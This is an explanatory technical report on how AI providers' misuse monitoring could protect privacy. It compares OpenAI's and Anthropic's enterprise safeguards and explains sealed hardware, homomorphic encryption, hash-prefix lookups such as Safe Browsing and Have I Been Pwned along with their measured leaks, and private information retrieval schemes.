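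On this platform, AWS rather than Anthropic stores the text and may have people review what classifiers flag. AWS says it doesn't share the stored text with the companies that make the models. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic that classifiers flag, also for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full ZDR. So AWS keeps far more innocent text from Fable users than from users of OpenAI's models, but its automated checks have more context when they review Fable use.

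| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | In phases since 22 September 2026 | In phases; Anthropic still described it as upcoming in late November 2026 |
| What the monitor can compare | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | A rolling window of traffic |
| Where the records are | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | The customer's Amazon, Google or Microsoft storage, if the customer chooses this |
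| How long they stay | 30 days | Reports differ: 30 days, or a period the customer sets |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can hold a key that OpenAI needs to decrypt a record | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity of an alert, plus an index of records | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| How to appeal | The customer chooses what to share with OpenAI | Not specified in the announcement |
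| Review by the provider's staff | None, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Not required, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

### What a promise about staff leaves out

The main objection, which DeepLearning.AI makes in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, is that a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't rule out access by the company's systems. To scan a record, software that the company wrote has to unlock and read it, wherever the record is stored.

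The difference matters because employees write the software. A program that sends out "hacking, severe" today could, after an update, also send out the suspicious sentences or search for something else, such as leaks to journalists. An employer, a government or an intruder who controlled the updates could learn a great deal without any employee opening a transcript.

Neither company denies that its software reads the text. OpenAI promises only that "OpenAI personnel" don't get access, and Convective advises buyers to notice that this refers to people, not systems. OpenAI responds that only a limited signal comes back and that the content stays under the customer's control. Anthropic responds similarly that its customers can keep the records under their own keys, access rules and audit logs, and Douglas describes the monitoring as automated systems that Anthropic provides to the customer.

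These replies are persuasive on some of the risks. A curious employee has no archive to browse, and a thief who breaks into the provider's storage doesn't find every customer's prompts in one place. A customer that distrusts the monitor can also withdraw its key, though it may then lose access to the model.

A customer's audit log is weaker evidence of what the software does after it opens a record. The log can show that the monitor read a certain file at 3 a.m., but not whether it sent out one word or the whole file. The charge for moving data out of the customer's cloud account suggests that, in some configurations, Anthropic's monitor runs outside that account and the records are sent to it.

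Some customers have overstated the protection. Cognition, which makes AI software engineers, says in an endorsement on Anthropic's site that "customer data and identities never leave our side". That may be true of the stored logs, but the prompts still have to reach a computer that runs Claude.

The signal itself can also disclose information. A severe biological alert from a small vaccine company might hint at what the company is researching, even if none of the prompt is shared. OpenAI reduces this risk by limiting the signal to a category and a severity level, and broader categories reveal less.

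DeepLearning.AI asks whether someone suing the AI provider could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers, a legal question neither company has addressed. The provider doesn't possess the text, but its software can access it.

Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible, since security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, but that verification is the hard part. Outside auditors could inspect the software, but neither company had published an independent audit when DeepLearning.AI compared the two systems in September. Specialised hardware can also provide evidence, which a customer's computer can check each time it sends a request.

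### Sealed hardware and proof of what it runs

On an ordinary server, an administrator with full control can read the memory of any program. A trusted execution environment prevents this by having the processor encrypt a protected program's memory and block other software, including the operating system, from reading it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* compares it to a vault built into the machine's main processor and its graphics chips, which do most of an AI model's calculations. The environment can protect the user's prompts from the company running the server and protect the model from theft.

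A user needs some way to know that the vault is real and what is inside it. Remote attestation supplies this in four steps:

1. As the protected program starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can read it.

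If the operator secretly adds a line of code that copies prompts to a file, the program's hash changes and the device does not send anything. This addresses the worry about silent updates more directly than a promise about staff. Some cloud companies already let customers release a decryption key only to a program that passes such a check.

Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to establish that the program is harmless. If the published version copies prompts to a file, the hashes will still match. Misuse monitoring makes this harder because a provider has good reason to keep its detection rules secret from attackers. An outsider may then be able to confirm that the approved monitor is running without knowing what it reports.

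Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems. Each update gives the program a new hash, so someone must approve it again. Appeals are difficult because the design prevents anyone from reading the text, including the person who could clear an innocent customer.

Several large companies already run AI services this way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post from December 2025, cites Apple and Meta. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the software its servers run, and its devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. Meta's Private Processing offers AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, without letting Meta or WhatsApp read the messages. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to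 run its Gemini models in sealed hardware for features on Pixel phones.

These services show that sealed hardware can work for products with very large numbers of users. They are weaker evidence about monitoring, because Apple, Meta and Google built them to answer requests without the companies seeing those requests. A misuse monitor has to release some information, and users must be able to trust that it releases nothing else.

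When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their monitoring systems, neither company said that its system uses trusted execution environments or remote attestation. OpenAI is clearly interested in both. Tetali's talk explores them as a basis for safety monitoring, though its abstract doesn't mention Private Safety Processing. The December 2025 post quotes an OpenAI plan for features that would make private conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI, and interprets this as a plan for sealed hardware. But as publicly described, both monitoring systems rely on storage location, encryption keys and limits on staff access.

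The hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the protections of several widely used chips.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the provider's staff or hardware. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer. For example, a user could send encrypted versions of 3 and 4, and the server could add them without decrypting them and return an encrypted 7, which only the user could decrypt.

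A language model performs billions of such operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), and encryption makes every operation far slower. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper about running models in sealed hardware, reports that THOR, a 2025 system that uses homomorphic encryption on a graphics chip, runs at about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take about 33 minutes. THOR's designers tested it on BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards, so a leading chatbot would be slower still.

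Other methods split the calculation among several computers so that none of them sees the whole prompt. SPRINT, a 2026 system, combines this approach with random noise, but a provider must first retrain the model to work with it. *OpenPcc* concludes that overhead has so far kept cryptographic methods impractical for large language models. The paper presents its own alternative to those methods, but the figure for THOR supports its conclusion.

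Encrypting the prompt only for the misuse classifier would do little for privacy if the main model still needed the same prompt in readable form. A provider could try this to save money, since the classifier can be much smaller than the main model.

Even if it were fast, ordinary homomorphic encryption would have a problem specific to monitoring. The classifier's output is encrypted under the user's key, like the 7 in the example, so the provider would have to ask the user to decrypt it. A user planning an attack could refuse or lie about the result.

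## Checking a list by hash prefix, and what that leaks

A monitor can check a prompt for known dangers by matching it against a blocklist, without understanding the rest of the text. On this view, nobody has to open harmless conversations to find the ones that contain those dangers.

Google's Safe Browsing service, which covers more than 5 billion devices, warns people about phishing and malware sites. Google (2024) similarly says the version built into its Chrome browser does this without giving the company the addresses they visit.

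The service uses hash-prefix lookups. The user's device sends only the first few bytes of a hash, and the server returns every listed hash that begins with them. The method takes little computation and is widely deployed, including in password managers. Researchers have measured how much information it leaks.

### How Safe Browsing checks an address

In the first version of Safe Browsing, the browser sent Google the full address of each page it checked, so Google could have recorded people's browsing history. Google then moved to a list of short hash prefixes stored on the user's device. *Protocolv2Spec* (Casto, Fisher and colleagues, 2007), an early Google specification, gives saving bandwidth as the reason for using prefixes. The change also meant that the browser no longer sent Google any information about most of the pages people visited.

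Google's *Local List Mode* sets out the basic procedure as it works today. Take the page petsymposium.org/2016/cfp.php, where an academic privacy conference invited papers:

1. The browser derives several shorter addresses from the full one, because the blocklist may name a whole site or only part of it. Here it checks the full address, petsymposium.org/2016/ and petsymposium.org/.
2. It computes a 256-bit hash of each and keeps the first 32 bits. For the full address, these are e70ee6d1 (each character stands for four bits).
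3. It looks for each prefix in the list on the device. If none is there, it treats the page as safe and sends nothing.
4. If a prefix is on the list, the browser sends it to Google, which returns every full hash on the blocklist that starts with those 32 bits.
5. The browser compares the full hashes itself and warns the user if one matches.

Google receives the prefix in step 4, but no step tells it whether the address was really on the blocklist.

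Some of the prefixes Google receives come from harmless pages that happen to share a prefix with a dangerous one. *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?*, a post on the internet security blog Educated Guesswork, puts the blocklist at about 3 million entries. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit prefixes, so a harmless address has roughly a 1 in 1,400 chance of matching by accident. Because the browser checks several forms of each address, about one page in every few hundred triggers a query.

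### How many addresses share a prefix

The user's privacy in step 4 depends on other addresses having the same prefix. A 32-bit prefix has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible values. If the web had one billion addresses, each prefix would match an average of 0.23 addresses (10⁹ ÷ 2³²). About 79% of the addresses would have a unique prefix, and anyone with the full list could hash every address to find which page such a prefix came from.

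Google reported in 2013 that it knew of 60 trillion web addresses, or about 14,000 per prefix. Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015), in *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing*, calculated that at most 14,757 of them would share any one prefix. Someone who sees only the prefix e70ee6d1 therefore has thousands of candidate addresses. At the time, Chrome's privacy notice said that "Google cannot determine the real URL from this information".

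Privacy researchers call this kind of protection k-anonymity, meaning that each person or item looks the same as at least k − 1 others. But a large k can overstate the protection when some candidates are much more likely than others. In an example from Educated Guesswork, facebook.com shares a prefix with a meaningless domain name that almost nobody visits, so an observer who guessed Facebook would be correct nearly every time.

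Whole sites are also much easier to identify from a prefix than individual pages. Gerbet and colleagues calculated that no more than three of the roughly 271 million domain names registered in 2013 would share a prefix. Google can't tell from one prefix whether it stands for a site's front page or an obscure page on another site, but a well-known front page among the candidates is the obvious guess.

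### The password version

The service Have I Been Pwned tells people whether a password has appeared in a data breach. The user's device computes a 160-bit hash of the password and sends the server the hash's first five characters, or 20 bits. The server returns the remaining 35 characters of each breached password's hash that starts with the same five, as Cloudflare's *Pwned Passwords Padding (ft. Lava Lamps and Workers)* describes. The device then checks whether the rest of its own hash is in the reply.

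In an example from Hunt's *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*, the device sends only "21BD1", the first five characters of the password's hash. Sending the full hash would give the user no real anonymity, because anyone could type it into a search engine and find the password. Hundreds of breached passwords share each five-character prefix, and the user's password may not be among them.

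Safe Browsing uses a list on the device to filter out most checks, but this service has no such list, so every check sends a prefix. Hunt reports in *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI* that the service was handling an average of nearly 7,000 requests a second by December 2025.

Cloudflare's *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity*, which introduced the design, considered stronger cryptographic methods but rejected them, partly because they would have required about as much data transfer as downloading the entire list.

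### Several prefixes from one visit

Gerbet and colleagues found that a single prefix hides a page fairly well, but the protection can fail when Google receives several prefixes from the same user. They assumed an operator that has indexed the web, can connect a user's requests over time and can add any entry to the list. Browsers then sent an identifying cookie with each request, which made requests easy to connect. Google said it used the cookie only to monitor performance and catch bugs.

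Two unrelated addresses have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of sharing one prefix and a 1 in 18 quintillion chance (1 in 2⁶⁴) of sharing two. If a visit to one page produces two prefixes, chance matches with unrelated pages therefore no longer hide which page was visited. The remaining uncertainty is between pages on the same site, whose addresses have parts in common. For example, every page in the conference's 2016 folder produces the prefixes for petsymposium.org/2016/ and petsymposium.org/.

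The researchers used a public archive of web pages to measure how often this uncertainty would protect users. They examined one million popular sites, with about 1.16 billion addresses, and one million random sites, with about 428 million. On around 60% of the popular sites and 56% of the random ones, pages didn't overlap in this way, so two prefixes would identify a page. On the other sites, two prefixes would still reveal the site, and a few more could often identify the page.

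Prefixes from different visits can also be revealing. A person who opens the conference's call for papers and then its submission page is probably planning to submit a paper. An operator that receives the prefixes for both pages from the same user within a short time could infer this.

These are calculations of what an operator could infer, and the team found few signs that Google's list was set up to make such inferences. When they tested popular web addresses against the real lists, only 27 addresses on three sites matched more than one entry on Google's. The Russian search company Yandex ran a copy of the system with extra categories, and 1,352 addresses on 26 sites matched more than one entry there. Some of these sites were pornographic, so Yandex could have learned which one a person visited and, from the language version, perhaps the person's nationality.

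#### Who writes the list

The team also found "orphan" entries, prefixes for which the server had no full hash. Google had 159 among about 630,000 entries. On Yandex's phishing list, 31,325 of the 31,593 entries were orphans. When a visited address matches an orphan, the browser contacts the server even though the prefix corresponds to no known dangerous address. The researchers suggested that outdated lists or software errors, deliberate noise to confuse attackers, or tampering might explain the orphans, but couldn't establish which was right.

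Whatever their cause, the orphans showed that an operator can put any prefix on the list. Educated Guesswork explains how an operator could abuse this to find out who visits Facebook. The operator would publish Facebook's prefix and answer each query with an unrelated hash. The user would see no warning, and the operator would have a record of each likely visit.

This concern drew more attention in 2019, after security researchers reported that Apple was sending Safe Browsing data from Chinese users to the Chinese company Tencent. Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019) points out that outsiders can't easily check such a list for entries meant to track people, because the operators don't publish the addresses behind the prefixes. Users who trust Google not to add such entries may not trust every other operator, or the government that operator answers to.

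### Guessing a password from its prefix

With passwords, revealing a single prefix can make an account much easier to break into. *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019) simulated an attacker who knows a person's username and the prefix that person sent, and who tries to log in to their account on another website. The attacker might be the checking service or someone who has broken into it.

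The team used about 1.3 billion username-password pairs from real breaches. They set aside 1% as test cases and gave the rest to the simulated attacker to learn which passwords people tend to choose. They then ran five rounds of tests, each on 5,000 accounts. The table shows the percentage of passwords guessed for people who had no earlier breached password for the attacker to start from.

| What the attacker knows | Average number of breached passwords sharing the prefix | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
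|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username only | – | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Username and 12-bit prefix | 105,642 | 8.2% | 17.5% | 30.7% | 44.4% |
| Username and 16-bit prefix | 6,602 | 17.9% | 33.4% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| Username and 20-bit prefix, as in Have I Been Pwned | 413 | 32.9% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 71.1% |

The column for 10 guesses may be the most realistic, because many websites lock an account after about that many failed logins. Even with so few guesses, the 20-bit prefix raises the attacker's success rate from 1.5% to 49.5%.

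The leak is this large because people choose some passwords far more often than others. Suppose a user has the five-millionth most common password. An attacker who tries the most common passwords first would normally need five million guesses. A 20-bit prefix rules out all but about one password in a million, so the attacker now needs only about five.

Li and colleagues prove that, for users without an earlier breach, *q* guesses made with the prefix can succeed at most as often as *q* × *B* guesses made without it, where *B* is the number of possible prefixes. For Have I Been Pwned, *B* is 2²⁰, so 10 guesses with the prefix could succeed at most as often as about 10.5 million without it.

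Adding more breached passwords to the list doesn't fix this. Have I Been Pwned had about 501 million in 2019. Hunt reports in *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* that a later batch contained 625 million the service had never seen. Those would bring the average above 1,000 per prefix, but a 20-bit prefix still rules out the same share of possible passwords.

For people whose passwords had leaked before, the attacker could guess 55.7% of current passwords within 1,000 attempts without a hash prefix and 82.9% with a 20-bit prefix. The rate was already high without a prefix because many people reuse a password or change it only slightly.

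The researchers acknowledge that their simulation cautiously assumes the attacker can tell which user sent each prefix. That may be easy when a browser contacts the service directly. It is harder when a website runs the checks for all its users, because their queries arrive mixed together from the website's own servers.

In a further test with 16-bit prefixes, an attacker did worse by linking two queries from the same user. The attacker saw the prefixes of two of the user's passwords and tried to guess the second password. An attack that used both prefixes found 26.0% of the passwords within 1,000 guesses, while one that ignored the first prefix found 58.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to their rough estimate of how a person's passwords resemble each other, and leave open how damaging a better attack would be.

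### Dummy requests and padding

Firefox tries to hide its real Safe Browsing query by sending dummy prefixes along with it. It always picks the same dummies for a given real prefix. If it chose new ones each time, an observer could compare repeated requests and see which prefix kept coming back.

Dummy prefixes make a single real prefix harder to interpret, but Gerbet and colleagues found that they fail when the browser sends several real prefixes together. If a request contains the prefixes of both a site and one of its pages, the chance that the browser picked that exact pair as dummies is negligible.

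The team proposed sending one prefix at a time instead, starting with the one for the whole site. If Google confirms that the site is dangerous, the browser can warn the user without sending the rest. Otherwise, Google could still identify the site but not the page. Google's *Real Time Mode*, part of the current specification, allows browsers to send prefixes in separate requests or to mix in random ones, up to 30 per request. It doesn't require either, so the protection depends on the browser.

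Have I Been Pwned can pad its replies with a varying amount of filler to protect users from someone watching the network. Such an observer can't read an encrypted reply but can see its length, which might indicate which prefix the user sent. Padding doesn't hide the prefix from the service itself, and Hunt notes in *Enhancing Pwned Passwords Privacy with Padding* that it makes the replies much larger.

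### Evening out the buckets

Li and colleagues designed a countermeasure for the leak caused by some passwords being more common than others. They divide the breached passwords into groups called buckets, and the device requests one bucket by number. An ordinary prefix lookup puts each password in exactly one bucket, but their design puts common passwords in many buckets and the most common in all of them. The device picks at random from the buckets that could hold the user's password, so the bucket number reveals little about whether that password is common.

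The designer has to decide in advance how many guesses to protect against. When the system was set for 100 guesses, the attacker did no better within the first 100 guesses than with the username alone. Within 1,000 guesses, the attacker found 8.0% of passwords, compared with 5.8% using the username alone. But when the system was set for 10 guesses, an attacker with 1,000 guesses found 70.8%, about as many as with an ordinary 20-bit prefix.

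With this protection, each lookup used about 558 kilobytes instead of 32 and took 527 milliseconds instead of 220. The device also has to store an 8.9-megabyte model of how common different passwords are.

The method also depends on the accuracy of that model. The researchers tested it on passwords from a simulated website that banned short and common ones, without adjusting the model to those rules. An attacker who knew the bucket number succeeded within 1,000 guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 3.4% without it. In the same test, an ordinary 16-bit prefix raised the success rate to 48.9%.

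Checking the same password repeatedly also leaks information if the device picks a new bucket each time, because an observer can narrow down the password by ruling out any that aren't in every bucket requested. The device can store a random number that makes it choose the same bucket every time, but this doesn't help if the user checks the password on a second device and the observer can connect the two.

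#### Using the username instead

A service that stores usernames together with passwords can avoid the password leak more simply by choosing the bucket from a hash of the username alone. Li and colleagues showed that the bucket number then gives an attacker no advantage in guessing the password, as long as the username and password are unrelated.

Google's Password Checkup originally used a 16-bit prefix of the username and password hashed together. It later switched to hashing the username alone, according to *Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2021). The new prefix gives Google a better clue to who is asking. Li and colleagues considered the trade-off worthwhile.

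Have I Been Pwned can't use this method for its password check because it doesn't store usernames and passwords together. Keeping them apart is a safety measure, since a thief who stole its list couldn't use it to log in to people's accounts.

### Hiding the sender

Chrome now uses a relay to separate the prefix from the person who sent it. Google introduced the relay in 2024, when it also made Chrome send more prefixes. By then, most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes, while Chrome updated its local list only every 30 to 60 minutes, so many of them appeared and disappeared between updates.

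Chrome therefore began to check addresses against Google's live list. It now sends a prefix for any address that isn't on a stored list of probably safe sites or in its recent results, whereas before it sent one only when an address looked suspicious. Without further protection, Google would have received prefixes from a much larger part of people's browsing.

To prevent this, Chrome encrypts the prefixes so that only Google can read them, and sends them to a server run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly removes the user's IP address (the number that identifies a device's internet connection) before passing the encrypted prefixes to Google, so Google doesn't see who sent them. Google says it also can't connect one user's checks with each other, because they arrive mixed with those of other Chrome users.

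The arrangement protects users' privacy only if Google and Fastly keep their records separate. If they combined them, whether voluntarily or under a court order, they could match prefixes to people again. Google's *Overview* of the current system describes the relay as optional for other software that uses Safe Browsing, so users of that software may not have it.

A relay doesn't make the prefixes harder to interpret. If Chrome sends the prefixes of a site and a page together, Google may still be able to identify the page, though not the visitor.

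The pages a person visits sometimes identify them. Educated Guesswork gives the example of someone who opens their own profile on a programming site, the editing page of their personal website and a friend's Instagram account. Anyone who could link these visits could guess the person's name without an IP address. Browsing habits can also single a person out. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2023) reports that minimal browsing data was enough to single out 95% of the people in its dataset. Chrome's relay reduces this risk by encrypting each request separately, but requests sent close together may still be linkable by their timing.

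Educated Guesswork suggests another option: sending devices a list of longer hashes, perhaps 128 bits each. Accidental matches would almost never happen, so the browser would not need to check matches with the server, and Google would receive no prefixes. The download would be about four times as large, and the list would still be out of date between updates, which is the problem that led Chrome to live checks.

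Longer hashes can also expose the list. Gerbet and colleagues cite a secret blocklist of about 3,000 web addresses that a German federal agency distributed as full hashes. Hackers recovered 99% of the entries. Google's and Yandex's lists proved much harder to reconstruct, partly because they change quickly. Private information retrieval (PIR), which lets someone look up an entry without the server learning which one, would remove the prefix leak entirely but require more computation.

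### What would carry over to prompts

If an AI provider used hash-prefix lookups to check its users' prompts, it would play the role of the browser, and the blocklist's owner would play the role of Google. Any leak would be to the list's owner, since the provider already has the prompts.

The provider would send queries about all its customers from its own servers, much as a website does when it checks passwords. This would give users some protection, because the list's owner wouldn't see their individual IP addresses. The provider could lose this advantage by attaching a customer number to each query or by sending all the queries from one conversation together.

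The published results should apply almost unchanged to web addresses and passwords that people paste into prompts. An address has the same hash in a chatbot as in a browser, so the list's owner could interpret its prefix the same way.

How much a prefix would leak is less clear if a provider hashed whole prompts or passages of text. Researchers can reverse the prefixes of web addresses and passwords because they can list most of the plausible candidates. Nobody could list every paragraph someone might write, so a prefix from a long, original prompt would probably reveal very little. But an observer who already has the text, such as a stock phrase or a passage from a published document, can hash it and compare the prefixes.

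The effect of uneven popularity is also uncertain for prompts. Li and colleagues could measure it for passwords because breaches had supplied more than a billion real username-password pairs, but neither their study nor the work on Safe Browsing tested prompts. Some prompts are surely common, such as a request to summarise an attached document, but how much that would help an observer depends on how many other texts share the prefix and how often people use them.

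The risk from linked queries would very probably remain, because the messages in a conversation are related and a customer may send thousands of them over months. Search queries are a close comparison, since they are also free text that builds up over time. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) criticises the European Commission's plan for anonymising search data that Google would have to share with competitors, partly because the records accumulate over years and give an attacker more and more to combine. Those records contain much more than hash prefixes, so the comparison shows why linking matters but not how much prefixes would leak.

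Rewording a text defeats an exact match, so a provider might also want looser matching. Some hash functions give similar inputs similar hashes, but that similarity can leak information. Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, studied FLoC, a Google proposal that used such hashes to target advertising. They reconstructed at least 10% of the browsing history of 30% of users from the hashes alone.

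Pal and colleagues built a safer system for passwords, which Cloudflare has deployed. It generates likely variations of each breached password and checks whether the user's password exactly matches any of them, while keeping the user's password hidden from the server. In simulations, it cut the success of attackers who try such variations by 94%.

But the variations made it easier for a dishonest user to extract passwords from the list. With 100 variations of each password, such a user could compromise 2.8 times as many accounts in 1,000 guesses as with exact matching. Removing the 10,000 most common passwords and their variations from the list brought the risk below that of existing services. A sentence can vary in many more ways than a password, so it isn't clear that the same approach would work for prompts.

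## Checking a list without revealing the query

Private information retrieval (PIR) avoids the leak from hash prefixes. It lets someone fetch a record from a database without its operator learning which record.

With private information retrieval (PIR), an AI provider could check every link in every prompt against a security firm's blocklist without the firm learning anything about the links. The check would not need a classifier to infer the user's intent, because it only tests whether an address is on the list.

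The firm wouldn't have to hand over its list either. Meta's *How Advanced Browsing Protection Works in Messenger* (2026) describes a private check for links in encrypted chats. It explains that Meta doesn't send the list to users because it is too large, it changes often, and attackers could use it to get around the check.

This approach is attractive because it protects both the person's data and the list. Its limits are the overhead of the cryptography and the question of who learns the result.

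### Two servers and eight bits

The oldest form of PIR dates from 1995 and uses two servers with identical copies of the list. Suppose the list has eight positions, one for each of eight web addresses, and a 1 marks a dangerous address:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A user wants to know about position 5.

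1. The user's device flips a coin for each position to choose a random set, say 1, 3, 4 and 8. It sends this set to server A.
2. The device changes the set at position 5 only. Since 5 isn't in the set, the device adds it. (If 5 had been there, the device would have removed it.) It sends the new set, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8, to server B.
3. Server A looks at its positions and finds 0, 1, 0 and 1. That is an even number of 1s, so it replies "even".
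4. Server B finds 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and replies "odd".
5. The two sets differ only at position 5, so that position must account for the different replies. It holds a 1, and the address is dangerous.

Neither server can tell which position the user wanted. Server A receives a set chosen by eight coin flips, so each of the 256 possible sets is equally likely. The same is true of the set Server B receives, because changing one position of a random set gives another random set.

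With an eight-bit list, this method transfers more data than downloading the whole list, because the device sends eight bits to each server. It transfers less data when the list is long. For example, a million bits can be arranged as a square with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The device sends each server a random set of columns, and the server replies with "even" or "odd" for every row. This takes about 4,000 bits in total instead of a million.

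If the two servers share the sets they received, they can identify the user's query, because it is the only position where the sets differ. *Information-Theoretic PIR* (Ragavan, 2026) defines privacy to mean that an attacker who controls one server learns nothing about the query, even if that server deviates from the protocol. A correct answer is guaranteed only if both servers follow the protocol. In the example, server A could make the dangerous address look safe by replying "odd".

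Chrome's relay relies on a similar promise that two companies will not combine their records. In *FrodoPIR*, Davidson, Pestana and Celi (2023) consider it unrealistic in many practical settings to find servers that will run such a service together without colluding. A provider would need a second organisation willing to hold the full blocklist, keep it up to date and answer every query, yet independent enough for users to trust.

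### Checklist and work done in advance

In the basic method, each server reads about half the list for every query. *Private Blocklist Lookups with Checklist* (Kogan and Corrigan-Gibbs, 2021) describes a two-server system that avoids this by doing much of the work before the user has a query.

In the eight-bit list example, the device asks server A about several random sets of positions while idle and stores the replies. One set is positions 2, 5 and 8, which all hold 1s, so server A replies "odd". Later, the user wants to check position 5. The device finds a stored set that contains 5, removes 5 and asks server B about the remaining positions, 2 and 8. Server B replies "even". Removing position 5 changed the answer from odd to even, so position 5 holds a 1.

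Server B had to read only two positions instead of most of the list. For a million entries, the sets would have roughly a thousand members each. The real protocol needs extra steps, because a server that always received sets without the wanted position could rule out every position in them. The device also replaces each stored set after using it.

If position 8 of the list switches from 1 to 0 after the preparation, every stored reply for a set containing 8 becomes wrong. The code that Kogan and Corrigan-Gibbs released handles such changes by dividing the list into parts of increasing size and putting new entries in the smallest part, so most updates require the device to repeat only a little of the preparation.

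Kogan and Corrigan-Gibbs modified Firefox to check Safe Browsing's blocklist through Checklist, so the servers no longer received partial hashes of any address. This required 3.3 times as much communication and 9.8 times as much server computation as ordinary Safe Browsing. The best earlier two-server PIR would have required 6.7 times as much server computation as Checklist.

Ordinary Safe Browsing costs very little to run, so a tenfold increase needn't make Checklist expensive in absolute terms. But the increase would apply to lookups from billions of devices, and a second, independent organisation would still have to run the other server.

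### One server instead of two

Single-server PIR replaces the promise not to collude with encryption. Educated Guesswork's *ELI15* explains the basic method with a small square of records. Here is a version with numbers:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

A user who wants the 5 in row 2 sends the server three numbers, 0, 0 and 1, to select column 3. For each row, the server multiplies the entries by these numbers and adds the products. Row 1 gives 4×0 + 7×0 + 2×1 = 2, row 2 gives 5 and row 3 gives 6. The user reads the second result and ignores the others.

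If the user sent the three numbers unencrypted, the position of the 1 would reveal the column. So the user sends them under homomorphic encryption, which lets the server do the same sums without decrypting them. The encrypted values don't show the server which one is the 1. The server returns encrypted versions of 2, 5 and 6 that only the user can read.

In real systems, as in this example, the server has to process every record, because skipping one would reveal that the user didn't want it. The user also receives the whole column, which here includes two records they didn't request. PIR alone hides the query but does not fully protect the list, so an operator with a secret blocklist needs additional protection for it.

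Checking a blocklist is also difficult because the user knows the address they want to check but not where it would be on the list. *Call Me By My Name* (Celi and Davidson, 2024) presents ChalametPIR, a system that lets users search by the string itself. It combines PIR with a compact data structure that converts a string into places in a table.

#### How SimplePIR saves work

Early single-server schemes were so slow that sending the whole database was often quicker. Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *One Server for the Price of Two*, achieved a large speed-up with a scheme called SimplePIR. It uses a form of encryption in which a message *m* becomes

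*c* = *a*·*s* + *e* + Δ*m*

where *s* is the user's secret, *a* is a list of random numbers that anyone may see, *e* is a small random error and Δ is a large fixed number. Suppose Δ is 100, the message is 1, *a*·*s* comes to 4,217 and the error is 3. The user sends *a* and the value 4,320. Anyone who knows the secret can subtract 4,217, get 103, and round to the nearest hundred to recover the 1. To everyone else, 4,320 looks like a random number. Cryptographers call the assumption behind this "learning with errors", and they believe it holds even against quantum computers.

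For each encrypted number, *a* contains 1,024 random numbers and *c* is a single number. Most of the server's work therefore involves *a*, which doesn't depend on the user's query. SimplePIR uses the same public random numbers for everyone, so the server can multiply them by the database once, in advance, and give every user the result, called a hint. Wu (2026), in *Recent Advances in Private Information Retrieval*, estimates that this reduces the operations per database entry from roughly 2,000 to 2.

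For a 1-gigabyte database, the user downloads a 121-megabyte hint and then exchanges 242 kilobytes per query. One processor core can process about 10 gigabytes a second, so it answers a query in about a tenth of a second. A second version, DoublePIR, shrinks the hint to 16 megabytes, but its queries are slightly larger and slower.

The hint goes out of date whenever the database changes. This hardly matters for an encyclopedia, but most unsafe sites appear and disappear within minutes. If users had to download a new 16-megabyte hint every few minutes, a different system would serve them better.

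### What a private lookup costs

Newer schemes get rid of the advance download. The server compresses the hint and includes the part the user needs in its reply. YPIR, from 2024, does this with little loss of speed. Wu compared it with two other schemes on an 8-gigabyte database:

| | Advance download | Sent per query | Received per query | Data one core processes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
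| DoublePIR | 14 MB | 960 KB | 12 KB | 12.5 GB |
| HintlessPIR | None | 1.4 MB | 1.7 MB | 4.9 GB |
| YPIR | None | 1.5 MB | 12 KB | 11.6 GB |

At these speeds, a YPIR query takes one core about 0.7 seconds. In *YPIR*, Menon and Wu (2024) considered browsers that check whether websites' security certificates appear in public logs, and calculated that daily updates would cost 48 times as much with the earlier scheme as with YPIR.

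The best published results have since improved. *InsPIRe* (Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a design from Google and two universities, needs no advance download. Compared with YPIR, it cuts communication per query by up to half and processes data up to 25% faster. *VIA* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) also aims for low communication with a single server.

Graphics chips help even more. In Wu's figures, a single Nvidia L4 processes one query at 143 gigabytes a second, or about 0.06 seconds for the 8-gigabyte database. It can process 128 users' queries together in about 0.12 seconds, which is less than a thousandth of a second of chip time per query.

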